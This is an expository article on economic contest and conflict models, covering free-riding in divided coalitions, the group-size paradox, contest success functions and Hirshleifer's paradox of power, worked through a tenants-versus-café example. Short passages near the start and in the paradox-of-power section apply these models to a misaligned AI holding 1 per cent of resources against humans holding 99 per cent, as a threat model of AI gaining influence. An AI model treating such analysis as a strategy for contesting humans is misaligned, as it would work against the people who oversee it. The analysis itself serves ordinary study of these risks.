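# Contest and Conflict Models of Unified and Divided Coalitions

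## What these models compare: one cohesive side and a larger divided one

Contest and conflict models are mathematical descriptions of struggles in which each side uses up resources to defeat the other. Economists and political scientists apply them to lawsuits, elections and wars, and military analysts have developed their own since the First World War. The models can be used to study when a small actor with a single decision-maker can beat a larger opponent made up of many parties, each with its own interests.

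The economist Vilfredo Pareto argued in a passage on tariffs that if a measure costs a thousand people one franc each and gives a thousand francs to one individual, that individual will work hard for it and the thousand will barely resist, although the total at stake is the same on both sides. *Collective Action and the Group Size Paradox* (Esteban and Ray, 2001) quotes the passage and contrasts it with the old maxim "divide and conquer". If small groups were more potent, a ruler who split the opposition into smaller groups would face more effective resistance, yet rulers have followed the maxim almost everywhere. Distinguishing size from cohesion resolves part of the puzzle, because Pareto's beneficiary is a single decision-maker, while splitting an opposition creates more of them.

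People who study the risks of advanced AI make the same comparison between a misaligned AI, whose goals conflict with human goals, and the humans who hold all but a small share of the world's resources. *The strategy-stealing assumption*, by the AI researcher Paul Christiano (2019), considers the assumption that a group of humans with about as many resources as such an AI could gain about as much influence over the future. Humans with 99 per cent of the resources would then seem safe from an AI with 1 per cent, but only if they can use enough of their share against it.

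### Contests, equilibrium and free-riding

*Experimental Research on Contests* (Chowdhury, Kovenock and Mukherjee, 2024) defines a contest as a competition for a prize in which the competitors, called players, spend resources that they cannot get back, whether they win or lose. Whatever they spend, such as money, time or soldiers, is called effort. Corchón's *The theory of contests* adds a cost for each level of effort and a rule, the contest success function, that turns everyone's efforts into chances of winning. Its opening example is an election in which each of two parties has a chance of taking office equal to its share of all the advertising. The same structure fits a war, where the prize is territory or resources and the effort is military spending. If the players can divide the prize, the chance of winning can also stand for a share of it.

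Suppose ten tenants have a garden behind their building, and the owner of the café next door has asked the council for permission to put tables there. Each side's chance of winning equals its share of the total hours spent on letter-writing and lobbying. Keeping the garden is worth ten hours of effort to each tenant, or a hundred hours in total, while getting it is worth forty hours to the café owner. By this measure, the tenants are the larger side by two and a half to one.

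The models predict that people will settle on a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player can gain by changing only their own choice. The mathematician John Nash defined the concept in 1950. In the equilibrium here, the café owner puts in 6.4 hours and the ten tenants put in 1.6 hours between them, so the tenants hold a fifth of the tickets and have a 20 per cent chance of keeping the garden.

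Ten tenants who together stand to lose a garden worth a hundred hours stop after a combined 1.6 hours of letter-writing because each counts only their own benefit. At that point, further letters raise the chance of keeping the garden at a rate of ten percentage points per hour. Each tenant values the garden at ten hours, so the gain to the one writing is worth one hour per hour of work, which gives them no reason to continue, even though the gain to all ten is worth ten. This is free-riding: contributing less than would be best for the group because one also benefits from what the others do. It can happen even if no tenant is lazy or mistaken. The equilibrium also does not determine who does the work. One tenant may write every letter, a possibility that Sheremeta (2015), in *Behavior in Group Contests*, notes for a similar model.

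If a tenants' association decided how many hours everyone gives, with the interests of all ten in view, it would order about 20.4 hours in total. The café owner, facing a stronger opponent, would increase their own effort to about 8.2 hours, but the tenants' chance of winning would still rise from 20 to 71 per cent. The tenants would have the same numbers and the same wishes as before. The only difference is that they would change from a divided side, whose members share an opponent but each choose their own effort in their own interest, to a unified side, which chooses all its effort as one decision-maker.

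A unified side can therefore contain any number of people. *Groups in conflict* (Mayoral and Ray, 2022) models whole ethnic groups this way, with a leader who draws effort from every member to maximise the payoff per head. This is a strong assumption about real groups, and most of the theory of divided sides comes from dropping it.

### Public and private prizes

How much free-riding hurts depends partly on the prize. Each member of the winning group enjoys a public prize in full, however many members there are. The garden is public if it never gets crowded. If the prize is private, the members must divide it. Esteban and Ray stress that both terms are relative to the group, so a public prize may exclude everyone outside it.

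The difference appears if ten more tenants move in. The garden is still worth ten hours to each tenant, and the divided tenants' chance of keeping it stays at 20 per cent. If the land held ten parking spaces instead, worth a hundred hours in total, the twenty tenants would have to share them, and each tenant's share would be worth only five hours. Their chance would fall to 11 per cent. The larger group would be weaker, which is the kind of result that Mancur Olson's argument about large groups is famous for. This result does not hold under all conditions, and in this example it depends on the assumption that each hour of effort is as burdensome as the last.

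Real prizes often combine private and public elements. In an example from Esteban and Ray, a movement for regional autonomy may want both the region's natural resources, which its members would have to split, and the feeling of independence, which they could all enjoy without dividing it. Mayoral and Ray's main example of a private prize is oil, and their example of a public one is political and civil rights. Public prizes also include the power to impose a religion or an ideology on everyone else, so they need not be benevolent.

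They then looked at ethnic groups around the world and the share of years that each spent in armed conflict between 1960 and 2006. Group size alone had no significant relation to fighting. When they separated the prizes, oil in a group's homeland was associated with more conflict among smaller groups, and a lack of rights in the country with more conflict among larger ones. These results are not evidence about which groups win. In the model behind them, small groups fight over oil even though they are less likely to win than large groups, because their chance of winning is still high compared with the small share they would get if everybody divided the oil equally.

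### Effective size and coordination loss

One way to compare a cohesive side with a larger divided one is to use the divided side's effective size, which is the size of a perfectly coordinated group that would do as well against the same opponent. If a group of 100 does only as well as a coordinated group of 10, its effective size is 10. Its coordination loss, the fraction of its combined strength that division keeps it from using, is 90 per cent. A unified opponent with 20 members of the same kind would be twice as strong, despite being a fifth of the size.

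A single tenant against the café owner would put in the same 1.6 hours as the ten divided tenants together and have the same 20 per cent chance of winning, so the effective size of the ten is 1 and their loss is also 90 per cent. The loss is this large because each hour in the example is as hard for a tenant to spare as the one before. In practice, the tenth evening of letter-writing is harder to spare than the first, so a side that can spread the work over many people has an advantage, and the loss is smaller.

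So a group's coordination loss changes with the prize, the cost of effort and the way members' contributions combine. It is a measure of strength but a poor guide to members' welfare, because those who contribute less also save effort. For this reason, Esteban and Ray treat the payoff per member as a second standard of success, separate from the chance of winning.

### Contest models and attrition models

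The tenants' dispute is an example of a contest model, in which the sides choose how much to spend and a formula converts the spending into a chance of victory. The other family is attrition models, in which the forces are set at the start and wear each other down. The disadvantage of being divided arises differently in the two families.

Jia and Skaperdas (2011), in *Technologies of Conflict*, describe war as a kind of production in which soldiers, engineers, weapons and logistics produce military capacity. The capacities of two enemies then work against each other, and the result is a win or a loss, each with some probability. A contest success function represents this whole last step in one formula, without modelling battles, terrain or the order in which units meet. This makes it general enough to cover a lawsuit as well as a war, but the formula has to stand in for everything that happens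 between the first shot and the last. Jia and Skaperdas found very little research that estimates such functions from real wars, and they suggest that the scarcity of data on battles is one reason.

Contest models also simplify the people in them. Sheremeta points out that the usual predictions assume people are purely self-interested, fully rational and correct about what others will do. These predictions leave out loyalty to one's own side and hatred of the other. Such models may therefore overstate how badly a divided group will do, at least where its members care about each other.

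Attrition models are older. According to the textbook chapter *An Introduction to Contests*, the Russian general Mikhail Osipov and the English engineer Frederick Lanchester published the first mathematical model of war between two armies in 1915–1916. In the model's basic form, an army's losses over a period are proportional to its adversary's strength. Kress (2020), in *Lanchester Models for Irregular Warfare*, counts Lanchester's equations among the earliest and most important tools of combat modelling. The equations start with the number of fighters on each side and how effective each fighter is, then calculate losses until one side has no fighters left. The same starting forces always produce the same winner, whereas a contest model gives the weaker side some chance of winning.

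Nobody in an attrition model decides how much to contribute, so free-riding cannot arise. The model can still show the disadvantage of fighting separately. *Lanchester combat models* (MacKay, 2005) gives a case in which the larger army wins if it fights as a whole but loses if its enemy can fight its two halves one after the other. The army has the same number of soldiers, and they are equally willing to fight, in both versions.

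The basic equations are clear, but they greatly simplify battle. They assume that everyone is fighting all the time, in what MacKay calls "constant tactically-blind slaughter". They leave out reserves, for example. When Winston Churchill visited the French headquarters in 1940 and asked where the strategic reserve was, he was told there was none, and he took the battle for lost. Someone who counted only troops and their firepower would have had no reason to ask. The equations also do not fit the records of past battles especially well. MacKay finds this unsurprising, since battles that left good records tend to have been a series of separate small engagements rather than one continuous mêlée.

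A contest model can explain why coalition members send too few troops, and an attrition model can explain what happens to the troops they do send. Since a coalition can lose strength at both stages, an estimate that uses only one kind of model may underestimate how much division weakens the coalition.

### The ways in which division costs strength

Free-riding is the most general of these problems and comes first in the list in Konrad's survey *Strategic aspects of fighting in alliances*. Some joint tasks, such as building a flood wall, also depend on the weakest member, so one poor contribution can waste all the others. Allies may expect to quarrel over the spoils, which makes victory worth less to each of them. In experiments that the Max Planck Society describes in *Once the conflict is over, solidarity in alliances goes out of the window*, allies together put in only half as much effort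 as their enemy, and even less when they foresaw a fight over the winnings. States may arm against partners they fear as well as against the common opponent. A coalition already large enough to win has a reason to exclude further partners, who would take a share of the gains, but it then goes without the strength they would have brought. Forces that do join may fight in separate places or at separate times and lose the advantage of their combined numbers. An opponent can then defeat them in detail, which means turning its whole force on one part of the coalition, beating that part, and going on to the next.

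## How effort becomes a chance of winning

In the dispute over the garden, each side's chance of winning equalled its share of the hours that both sides put in. This is the simplest contest success function. The economist Gordon Tullock made a more general one popular in 1980, in work on the money people spend to win favours from governments. It raises each side's effort to a power m before taking the share. If the two sides' efforts are F1 and F2, side 1 wins with probability

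p1 = F1^m / (F1^m + F2^m)

and side 2 wins otherwise. Economists call this the ratio form, because the chances depend only on how many times larger one effort is than the other. Twenty soldiers against ten have the same chance as 20,000 against 10,000.

The exponent m is the decisiveness of the contest. Suppose one side spends twice as much as the other. At m = 0, its extra effort has no effect and each side wins half the time. The bigger spender wins 67 per cent of the time at m = 1, 80 per cent at m = 2 and 94 per cent at m = 4. As m grows without limit, the bigger spender always wins, however small its lead. Economists call this extreme the all-pay auction, since the highest bidder takes the prize and the losers pay their bids too. Hirshleifer (1989) points out in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions* that Lanchester's attrition equations belong at the same extreme, because the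 stronger force in them is certain to win.

A low m means that luck matters a great deal. *Contest Functions*, by Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya, describes how to derive the ratio form from this idea. Each side's performance is its effort multiplied by a random factor, and the better performance wins. With the right kind of randomness, the chances of winning follow the formula exactly, and a higher m corresponds to less noise. The case m = 1 can also be interpreted as a search. If several firms run independent trials and the firm with the best design gets the patent, a firm that runs two thirds of the trials has a two-thirds chance of getting it.

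Most models keep m at or below 1. Skaperdas and Vaidya (2025), in *Guns, Lawyers, and Markets*, give the usual reason, that this guarantees an equilibrium in which nobody has to randomise. When two equal sides fight over a prize worth 100, the equilibrium formula says that each spends 25 times m. At m = 3, each would spend 75 for an even chance of winning 100, so either side would do better to give up. But if one side gives up, the other can cut its spending to almost nothing, which gives the first side a reason to come back, so no pair of fixed efforts is stable. The limit on m is therefore a mathematical convenience and not evidence that real wars are as noisy as a lottery.

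### A side that spends nothing

Under the ratio form, a side that spends nothing loses everything if its opponent spends anything. Peace cannot be an equilibrium because, if both sides spend nothing and split the prize equally, either can take all of it by spending a trivial amount.

Hirshleifer thought this was a serious flaw, because countries do sometimes stay at peace or surrender without a fight. A country that surrenders may also keep something, since it costs the victor effort to find and carry off all the spoils. He proposed a second formula, the difference form, which depends on F1 minus F2:

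p1 = 1 / (1 + e^(k(F2 − F1)))

Here e is the constant 2.718..., and k measures how much a given lead matters. Under this formula, a side that spends nothing still has some chance of winning, or some share of the prize, although either one shrinks as the opponent spends more.

In one of Hirshleifer's examples, k is 0.04 and both sides value the prize at 100. The first unit of effort then gains only as much as it costs, so neither side arms and each keeps half. In another example, one side values the prize at 400 and the other at 100. The first spends about 66, and the second spends nothing but still gets 6.7 per cent of the prize. Under the ratio form with m = 1, the second side would have a 20 per cent chance of winning, the same as the divided tenants would have against a café owner who valued winning four times as much as any one of them.

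The difference form also has a strange implication, since it gives 20 soldiers against ten the same chance of winning as 10,010 against 10,000. It seems more plausible when both armies are of a familiar size and nearly equal. Hirshleifer argued that an army gains most when it grows from slightly smaller than the enemy's to slightly larger, and under the difference form the benefit of an extra unit of effort does peak when the two sides are equal. He cited a study by the military historian T. N. Dupuy of fighting between Allied and German forces in the Second World War, in which the peak was close to equality. This is only weak evidence against the ratio form, because at m = 3 that form's peak is also fairly close to equality, at the point where one side has 79 per cent of the other's effort.

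Hirshleifer suggested that the ratio form suits open battlefields where both sides are well informed and weapons keep working, and that the difference form suits wars with refuges, poor information and tired victors. The difference form's conditions seem closer to most wars, but economists have used the ratio form much more. According to *Economics of Conflict* (Garfinkel and Skaperdas, 2007), the difference form leaves many standard models without an equilibrium in fixed efforts. *A Typology of Military Conflict Based on the Hirshleifer Contest* (Ewerhart, 2021) later solved the basic difference-form model completely and found four possible outcomes: peace, submission, insurgency and war.

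### The assumptions behind the formulas

In 1996 the economist Stergios Skaperdas showed that the ratio form follows from a short list of axioms. In plain words, they are:

1. The players' chances lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1.
2. Spending more raises a player's own chance and lowers everyone else's.
3. Only effort counts. If two players swapped efforts, they would swap chances.
4. How two players fare against each other depends on their own efforts and not on what any third player spends.
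5. Multiplying everyone's effort by the same number changes nobody's chance.

The first four axioms imply a formula that applies the same increasing function to each player's effort, then divides each player's result by the sum of all the results to get that player's chance of winning. The fifth axiom requires the function to be a power function, which gives the ratio form. If the fifth axiom instead requires that adding the same amount to everyone's effort leaves the chances unchanged, the formula takes the difference form.

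The third axiom fails whenever one side has a built-in advantage, such as better technology or a mountain range to defend. Giving the sides different weights easily repairs this. With a weight of 0.6 for the defender and 0.4 for the attacker, the defender wins 60 per cent of the time when both spend the same. The fourth axiom is harder to repair, and Jia and colleagues report research suggesting that it fails in many real contests. It would fail, for example, if a third army's presence tied down only one of the other two.

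Researchers have not established from data which formula is right, partly because effort is hard to observe and changes as the contest goes on. When Jia compared the formulas using professional basketball results, he had to discard games after 31 March, when some teams already knew how their season would end, and games in which one team led by 20 points or more after three quarters. Even with good data, the formulas are hard to tell apart because their predictions are very similar. A study of the 1986 National League baseball season found almost no difference between two of the main types. The choice of formula matters most in extreme contests, such as a fight in which one side has a hundredth of the other's resources, and ordinary contests are a poor guide to these.

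### The paradox of power

So far the sides have had no limit on what they can spend. Hirshleifer showed in 1991 that when there is a limit, a poorer side often improves its position by fighting, even though one might expect the limit to favour the richer side. He called this the paradox of power.

In *The Paradox of Power*, Heley (2022) models two sides that each divide their resources between production and fighting. Everything they produce goes into a common pool, and the contest determines how they split it. In the simplest version, output is additive, so a unit of productive effort adds one unit to the pool whichever side it comes from.

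Let the two sides' resources add up to 100. The pool then contains 100 − F1 − F2. With m = 1, side 1's income is

F1/(F1 + F2) × (100 − F1 − F2) = 100 × F1/(F1 + F2) − F1.

The right-hand side is the payoff in a contest for a prize of 100 in which each unit of effort reduces the payoff by 1. Side 1 gains by fighting more as long as 100 × F2/(F1 + F2)² is greater than 1, and side 2 does as long as 100 × F1/(F1 + F2)² is greater than 1. Both expressions equal 1 only when F1 = F2 = 25, so each side puts 25 into fighting. This leaves a pool of 50, of which each side receives 25.

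Neither side's starting resources appear in this answer. A side with 70 units and a side with 30 end up with the same income, although the first contributes 45 units to the pool and the second only 5. Whichever side moves a unit from production to fighting, the pool shrinks by the same amount and that side's odds improve by the same amount. Both sides therefore put the same amount into fighting, as long as each has enough resources to do so.

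The poorer side can put 25 units into fighting only if it has at least 25 of the 100 units. If its resources, R2, are smaller than that, it puts them all into fighting, because it would still gain from more effort. Its effort F2 then equals R2. The richer side raises its own effort, F1, until 100 × R2/(F1 + R2)² = 1, so total fighting effort is the square root of 100 × R2. The poorer side's share of the pool is R2 divided by that total, which simplifies to the square root of R2/100, or the square root of its share of resources.

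A side with 1 per cent of all resources therefore gets 10 per cent of the output. Of the 100 units of resources, the poorer side spends its single unit on fighting and the richer side spends 9, which leaves a pool of 90. The poorer side takes 9 of these and the richer side 81. The poorer side has no reason to spend less on fighting, since another unit would bring it 9 units of income for the 1 unit spent.

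The richer side could cut the poorer side's share to 2 per cent by spending 49 units, but the pool would shrink to 50 and the richer side's income would fall from 81 to 49. The poorer side gets 10 per cent because the richer side prefers a higher income to a larger share. This preference matters wherever the result is applied, including to Christiano's case of humans with 99 per cent of the resources against an AI with 1 per cent.

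### When the richer side pulls ahead

Higher decisiveness gives the richer side more for its money. At any m, a side that can afford its preferred effort keeps adding to it until the effort equals m times the opponent's share times the size of the pool. In the example above, that is 1 × 0.1 × 90 = 9. Solving this condition for other values of m gives the poorer side's share of output:

| Poorer side's share of resources | m = 1 | m = 2 | m = 4 |
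|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 20% | 45% | 30% | 15% |
| 10% | 32% | 17% | 7% |
| 1% | 10% | 3% | 0.9% |

For the two sides to end up equal, the poorer side must have at least a quarter of all resources at m = 1, a third at m = 2 and 40 per cent at m = 4. Garfinkel and Skaperdas note that Hirshleifer called this equal outcome the strong form of the paradox, and distinguished it from a weak form in which fighting only narrows the gap. A side with a tenth of the resources gets the weak form at m = 2 but falls further behind at m = 4. A side with 1 per cent falls further behind only when m exceeds about 3.7, so in this model conflict must be quite decisive before that side's small size becomes a disadvantage.

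The square root applies when m = 1, where the contest resembles a lottery. A small side with a 10 per cent chance of winning in that case has only a 3 per cent chance if m is 2. Nobody has good estimates of m for the conflicts that people most worry about.

Differences other than wealth can matter as much. If one side is four times as productive as the other and neither runs out of resources, then at m = 1 it puts half as much effort into fighting and gets only a third of the output, because each unit it moves into fighting reduces the shared output by more. Greater skill at fighting, by contrast, is an advantage. The lecture notes *Contest Models of War. The Paradox of Power* consider two nations fighting over something outside both of them, such as disputed territory. If the poorer nation's effort counts double, both nations still spend the same amount, provided they have the resources,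 but the poorer one wins two times out of three. Its expected gain, net of spending, is four times its rival's.

With a prize of this kind, the paradox depends on how large the poorer nation's resources are relative to the prize. At m = 1 and with equal skill, the two nations do equally well if the poorer one's resources are worth at least a quarter of the prize. If they are worth less, the poorer nation spends everything, and its chance of winning is the square root of the ratio of its resources to the value of the prize. If the prize is valuable enough, the richer nation spends everything too, and the paradox disappears. A side with 1 per cent of the combined resources then has a 1 per cent chance of winning at m = 1 and about one chance in 10,000 at m = 2.

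For the richer side to go that far at m = 1, the prize would have to be worth at least a hundred times everything the two sides own. Most territory or trade could not be worth that much, but survival might be, to a side that believes it is fighting for it. The paradox of power applies when the richer side has a better use for its resources than fighting.

### Experiments and objections

Durham, Hirshleifer and Smith (1998), in *Do the Rich Get Richer and the Poor Poorer?*, tested the model in 24 laboratory experiments with 279 people and found support for the paradox. A later chapter, *The Paradox of Power* (Durham, Hirshleifer and Smith, 2008), explains that poorer contenders have good reason to put relatively more into conflict, and that the richer side gains ground only when decisiveness is high enough. It also uses the paradox to explain why politics often moves income from the rich to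 the poor.

Chowdhury and colleagues describe a discouragement effect in other contest experiments. Weaker players expect to lose and so put in less effort, and stronger players may then relax as well. This is compatible with Hirshleifer's finding, because in theory discouragement happens when effort costs the weaker player more or the prize is worth less to them, and the poorer side in his model has neither handicap. Still, people in contest experiments often spend more than the equilibrium amount, and a richer side that did so would leave the poorer one with less than its square root.

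The model also assumes that only output is at risk. Each side's original resources are secure, so the loser keeps its land and workers. In many wars the winner takes these, so a small side that put everything into fighting and lost might have nothing left to fight with next time.

The model has only one round, however, and this is probably its most important omission. If each side's income became its resources for the next round, and both sides still thought only one round ahead, a side that started with 1 per cent of all resources would have 10 per cent after one round, 32 per cent after two and half after three. A richer side that foresaw this would have a strong reason to crush its rival in the first round, even if that meant sacrificing a lot of output.

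Garfinkel and Skaperdas make a similar argument about war in general: fighting can change the balance of power for a long time, so a side that cares about the future may choose war even when a settlement would leave it better off today. McBride and Skaperdas (2009) tested this in the laboratory and found that conflict became more likely when the future mattered more. But repetition can also help people make peace. In experiments by Lacomba, Lagos and colleagues, participants who met repeatedly put much less effort into fighting, because some groups stopped fighting altogether, often after a lot of early conflict. The difference may depend on whether winning one fight weakens the opponent in later ones.

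War in the model destroys nothing and lowers output only by taking people away from production. If it also destroyed a fixed fraction of the pool, the sides would fight just as hard and split what was left in the same proportions, because every possible payoff would shrink by the same fraction. But they would have more reason to negotiate. The effect on fighting can differ when one side controls the destruction. Lacomba and colleagues found that letting defeated players destroy resources could reduce fighting in one-off encounters, presumably because there was less to gain from winning.

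Additive output is another simplification. The equal split need not hold if the two sides' work is complementary, meaning each produces more when the other is also producing, or if each side's returns diminish. Both sides in the model are also unified, so the richer one loses nothing to free-riding.

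## Free-riding inside a group and whether larger groups lose

In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson argued that free-riding gets worse as a group grows. Each member has less reason to think their contribution matters, and if the prize is private, each also gets a smaller share. Olson concluded that "the larger the group, the less it will further its common interests". Economists call this the group-size paradox. If it held in general, new members would not make a divided coalition more of a threat to a small unified opponent.

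Members of larger groups tend to contribute less each, but the group's total effort can still be greater. A hundred people who give one hour each outwork ten people who give five. By the 1970s economists were arguing that Olson's conclusion that larger groups do worse held only when the prize was private, and that a larger group would do better when the prize was public. Esteban and Ray add that this paradox fits everyday experience badly. If small lobbies were stronger, the poorest people would lobby separately from the slightly less poor to keep public support for themselves. Large companies would stop rewarding senior staff with shares, since one person's work hardly moves the share price. Neither seems to happen, although there may be other reasons for this.

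### Public prizes with linear costs

The simplest case is a public prize with linear costs, where each hour of effort is as burdensome as the last. Katz, Nitzan and Rosenberg (1990), in *Rent-seeking for pure public goods*, studied groups of different sizes competing for such a prize. If everyone values winning equally, two groups make the same total effort and each has a 50 per cent chance of winning, even if one has a thousand members and the other has ten. Members stop adding effort when their group's total reaches a certain level, regardless of how many people supply it, which is why ten more tenants made no difference to the dispute over the garden.

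The result changes when some members value the prize more than others. *Effort Levels in Contests* (Baik 2001, first published in 1993) analyses this case, and *Optimal Group Contest* (Lee and Song) describes the outcome as extreme free-riding, in which only the members who value the prize most contribute. Suppose one of the ten tenants valued the garden at forty hours, as much as the café owner values the tables. That tenant and the café owner would each put in ten hours. The other nine tenants would do nothing, because another hour would raise the chance of winning by about 2.5 percentage points, which is worth only a quarter of an hour to each of them. The tenants' chance of winning would rise from 20 to 50 per cent.

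A keen member must also be able to contribute enough. If the keen tenant could spare only one hour, the others would work just long enough to bring the total back to 1.6 hours, and the group's chance of winning would again be 20 per cent. With linear costs, then, recruiting lukewarm allies does not raise that chance, however many join.

### Rising costs and mixed prizes

Esteban and Ray's model allows for prizes that are partly public and partly private, and for effort that becomes harder to spare as people give more of it. The benefit of winning to each member of a group of N is

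w = λP + (1 − λ)M/N

where P is the public component, M is the private component and λ, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight on the public one. The private component is split equally. A public component can still consist of money. A 10 per cent tariff gives each domestic producer the same protection however many producers there are, whereas an extra billion dollars for a health programme has to be shared among its users.

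The group's chance of winning, p, is its share of A, the total effort of all groups. Each member takes everyone else's effort as given and keeps contributing until

(1 − p) × w / A = the marginal cost of effort.

The left side is the value of one more unit of effort to the person making it, which is the increase in the group's chance of winning, (1 − p)/A, times that person's own benefit from winning. Members free-ride because this value leaves out the benefit to the rest of the group.

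The cost elasticity, α, measures how fast the marginal cost of effort rises. At α = 0 the cost is linear. At α = 1 it is quadratic, so doubling effort doubles the marginal cost, and at α = 2 doubling effort quadruples it. Esteban and Ray argue that marginal costs normally rise because people have limited time and few can borrow without limit to fund a campaign. They expect marginal costs to rise faster for the poor, who borrow on worse terms and are more likely to give time than money. This could explain why campaigns for welfare benefits rely on large groups while small groups lobby for tariffs. However, they do not estimate α, and all the results that follow depend on its value.

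Their first proposition compares groups of different sizes in the same contest. If α is always greater than 1, the larger group is more likely to win, however private the prize is. If α is smaller, the larger group is still more likely to win as long as the public component makes up at least a fraction 1 − α of what each member of the smaller group stands to gain. Suppose α is 0.5 and the private component is worth nine times as much as the public one. In a group of nine, each member's private share equals the public benefit, so half of each member's gain is public. Among groups of nine or more, the larger one is therefore more likely to win. Their second proposition shows that the same conditions apply when one group grows and all the others adjust their efforts.

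If the prize is purely private, doubling a group's size halves each member's reward. At α = 2, members cut their effort to 71 per cent of its previous level, so the group's total effort rises by 41 per cent. At α = 0.5, they cut it to a quarter, and the total halves. Both calculations leave out later adjustments as the odds change. A smaller reward reduces effort less when the cost of effort rises steeply, because people were already holding back to avoid that cost.

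Under the third proposition, members of larger groups are better off when the prize is purely public, since they win more often and each does less of the work. They are worse off when the prize is purely private, even if α is high enough to make the larger group more likely to win. If ten people compete against a single opponent for a private prize with quadratic effort costs, each side wins half the time. Net of effort costs, the single opponent can expect 37.5 per cent of the prize's value and each of the ten about 5 per cent. People may therefore have good reason to keep their group small even when a larger one would be stronger.

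### Ten divided members against one opponent

The condition for each person's effort also gives the odds in a contest between a divided group of n members and one opponent with the same cost curve as a single member. Let the marginal cost be the person's effort raised to the power α. The condition for each group member is

(1 − p) × w_n / A = (group's effort / n)^α

and the condition for the single opponent is

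p × w_1 / A = (opponent's effort)^α.

Here w_n is the benefit to each of the n members and w_1 is the benefit to the opponent. The odds of a group victory, R = p/(1 − p), equal the ratio of the two sides' efforts. Dividing the first condition by the second and rearranging gives

R^(1+α) = n^α × w_n/w_1.

With a public prize that everyone values equally, w_n equals w_1 and the odds are n^(α/(1+α)). With a private prize, w_n is w_1/n and the odds are n^((α−1)/(1+α)). *Group Size, Collective Action and Complementarities in Efforts* (Cheikbossian and Fayat, 2018) gives a formula for two groups of any size that leads to the same odds.

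If the group coordinated perfectly, it would count the benefit to all n members when choosing each one's effort. This multiplies the left side of the group's condition by n and the odds by n^(1/(1+α)). With a public prize, the odds then become exactly n, whatever the value of α. For ten members, the chances of beating the single opponent are:

| Prize and group | Linear cost (α = 0) | Quadratic cost (α = 1) | α = 2 |
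|---|---|---|---|
| Public, divided | 50% | 76% | 82% |
| Public, coordinated | 91% | 91% | 91% |
| Private, divided | 9% | 50% | 68% |
| Private, coordinated | 50% | 76% | 82% |

The group-size paradox appears only when the prize is private and costs are linear, in which case ten divided people do much worse than one. When costs are quadratic, size makes no difference to a divided group competing for a private prize, and when costs rise faster than that, size helps. A private prize handicaps even a coordinated group, because the ten together have no more to gain than their single opponent.

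In the dispute over the garden, the café owner valued winning four times as much as any one tenant. If costs were quadratic rather than linear, the ten tenants' chance of winning would rise from 20 to 61 per cent if they were divided, and from 71 to 83 per cent if they acted through an association. If the land held parking spaces instead, adding ten more tenants would leave the divided group's chance at 61 per cent with quadratic costs, whereas with linear costs it fell from 20 to 11 per cent.

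Division still weakens a group when costs rise. With a public prize, the effective size of a divided group is n^(α/(1+α)), whatever opponent it faces. At quadratic cost this is the square root of n, so ten divided people are as strong as about three coordinated ones, a hundred are as strong as ten, and a million have only an even chance against a unified thousand. The coordination losses are 68, 90 and 99.9 per cent. Between two divided groups, the larger always has the better chance of winning, but it wastes a larger fraction of its strength. This result is consistent with Olson's other claim, that larger groups fall further short of the best supply of a collective good.

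When the contest is more decisive, these differences in effort have a larger effect on who wins. Raising m from 1 to 2 squares the odds but leaves the ratio of the two sides' efforts unchanged. With a public prize and quadratic cost, ten divided members would win 91 per cent of the time and ten coordinated members 99 per cent. The divided group's effective size would still be about three.

### Survival as a prize

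When an enemy intends to kill everyone in a group, survival is close to a public prize, because one member's survival does not reduce another's chance of surviving. The territory, rank and wealth that survivors may gain afterwards are mostly private. A coalition fighting for its life therefore competes for a prize that is part public and part private, and its coordination loss depends on the proportions.

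In the table below, costs are quadratic and the group faces a single opponent, who values the prize as much as one person would if they received all of it. The group's members split the private part of the prize equally, without fighting over it.

| Public part of the prize's value | Ten members: chance of winning | Ten members: effective size | A thousand members: chance of winning | A thousand members: effective size |
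|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 76% | 3.2 | 97% | 32 |
| 50% | 70% | 2.9 | 96% | 31 |
| 10% | 58% | 1.8 | 91% | 28 |
| 0% | 50% | 1 | 50% | 1 |

In a large group, even a small public part of the prize provides most of the members' motivation. Each of a thousand members would enjoy that part in full but get only a thousandth of the private spoils. If survival, the public part, is only a tenth of the prize's value, a thousand members put in about half as much effort as they would if it were the whole prize, but they still win 91 per cent of the time. The mix of public and private value matters more for a coalition of ten, whose coordination loss ranges from 68 per cent when the prize is wholly public to 90 per cent when it is wholly private.

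High stakes can also stop free-riding altogether if people reach the limit of what they can give. Suppose ten members and their single opponent each have one unit of resources, and the cost of spending is linear up to that limit. If everyone spends everything, the last bit of a member's spending raises the group's chance of winning by about 0.8 percentage points per unit. A member will spend it if they value survival at more than 121 units, which is easy to believe. With a thousand members against the same opponent, the rate falls to about one in a million per unit. Few selfish people would give up everything they own to reduce their risk of death by one in a million. Against an opponent as strong as all thousand members combined, the rate would be one in 4,000, so members have less reason to free-ride against a strong enemy than against a weak one.

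However, survival is not always a public good. Members who can flee or make a separate peace can survive without a victory, so they have less reason to help the rest. And anyone who dies fighting does not enjoy the survival they helped secure, so the group's survival may be worth least to the people it needs most.

### Rewarding members for their effort

Splitting a private prize equally makes free-riding easy, since members who contribute nothing get as much as everyone else. Shmuel Nitzan's *Rent-seeking with non-identical sharing rules* (1991) considers groups that divide part of the prize equally and the rest in proportion to each member's effort. A group can use the proportional part to reward members for contributing.

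Such a rule can reverse the result. In the worst case in the table of ten against one, a private prize with linear costs, the group wins 9 per cent of the time if it divides the whole prize equally. If it divides the whole prize by effort, each member competes as hard as the single opponent does, and the group wins 91 per cent of the time. But the members are no better off, because the cost of the extra effort exactly offsets the gain from the better chance of winning. Under either rule, each member can expect less than 1 per cent of the prize's value after costs.

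In this example, if the group agrees in advance to divide half the prize equally and half by effort, it has a 50 per cent chance of winning. This is less than 91 per cent, but each member is three times as well off as under either extreme. A single decision-maker who chose the ten members' efforts to make them as well off as possible would achieve the same result.

Nitzan and Ueda (2011), in *Prize Sharing in Collective Contests*, let each group choose its own rule for sharing the prize and keep it secret from rivals. They found that the larger group always has the better chance of winning unless the prize is purely private. Groups with a better chance of winning also tend to share more equally, because they can ease the pressure on their members. Nitzan and Ueda exclude linear costs and assume that all members of a group are identical.

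The rule works only if the group can commit to it before the contest and can see what each member contributes. Nitzan and Ueda suspect that the paradox may return if members expect to settle the division after winning. Allies in a war may find both conditions hard to meet. A government that sent most of the troops has no guarantee that its partners will honour the agreement afterwards, and the allies may disagree about how to compare troops with money or ships.

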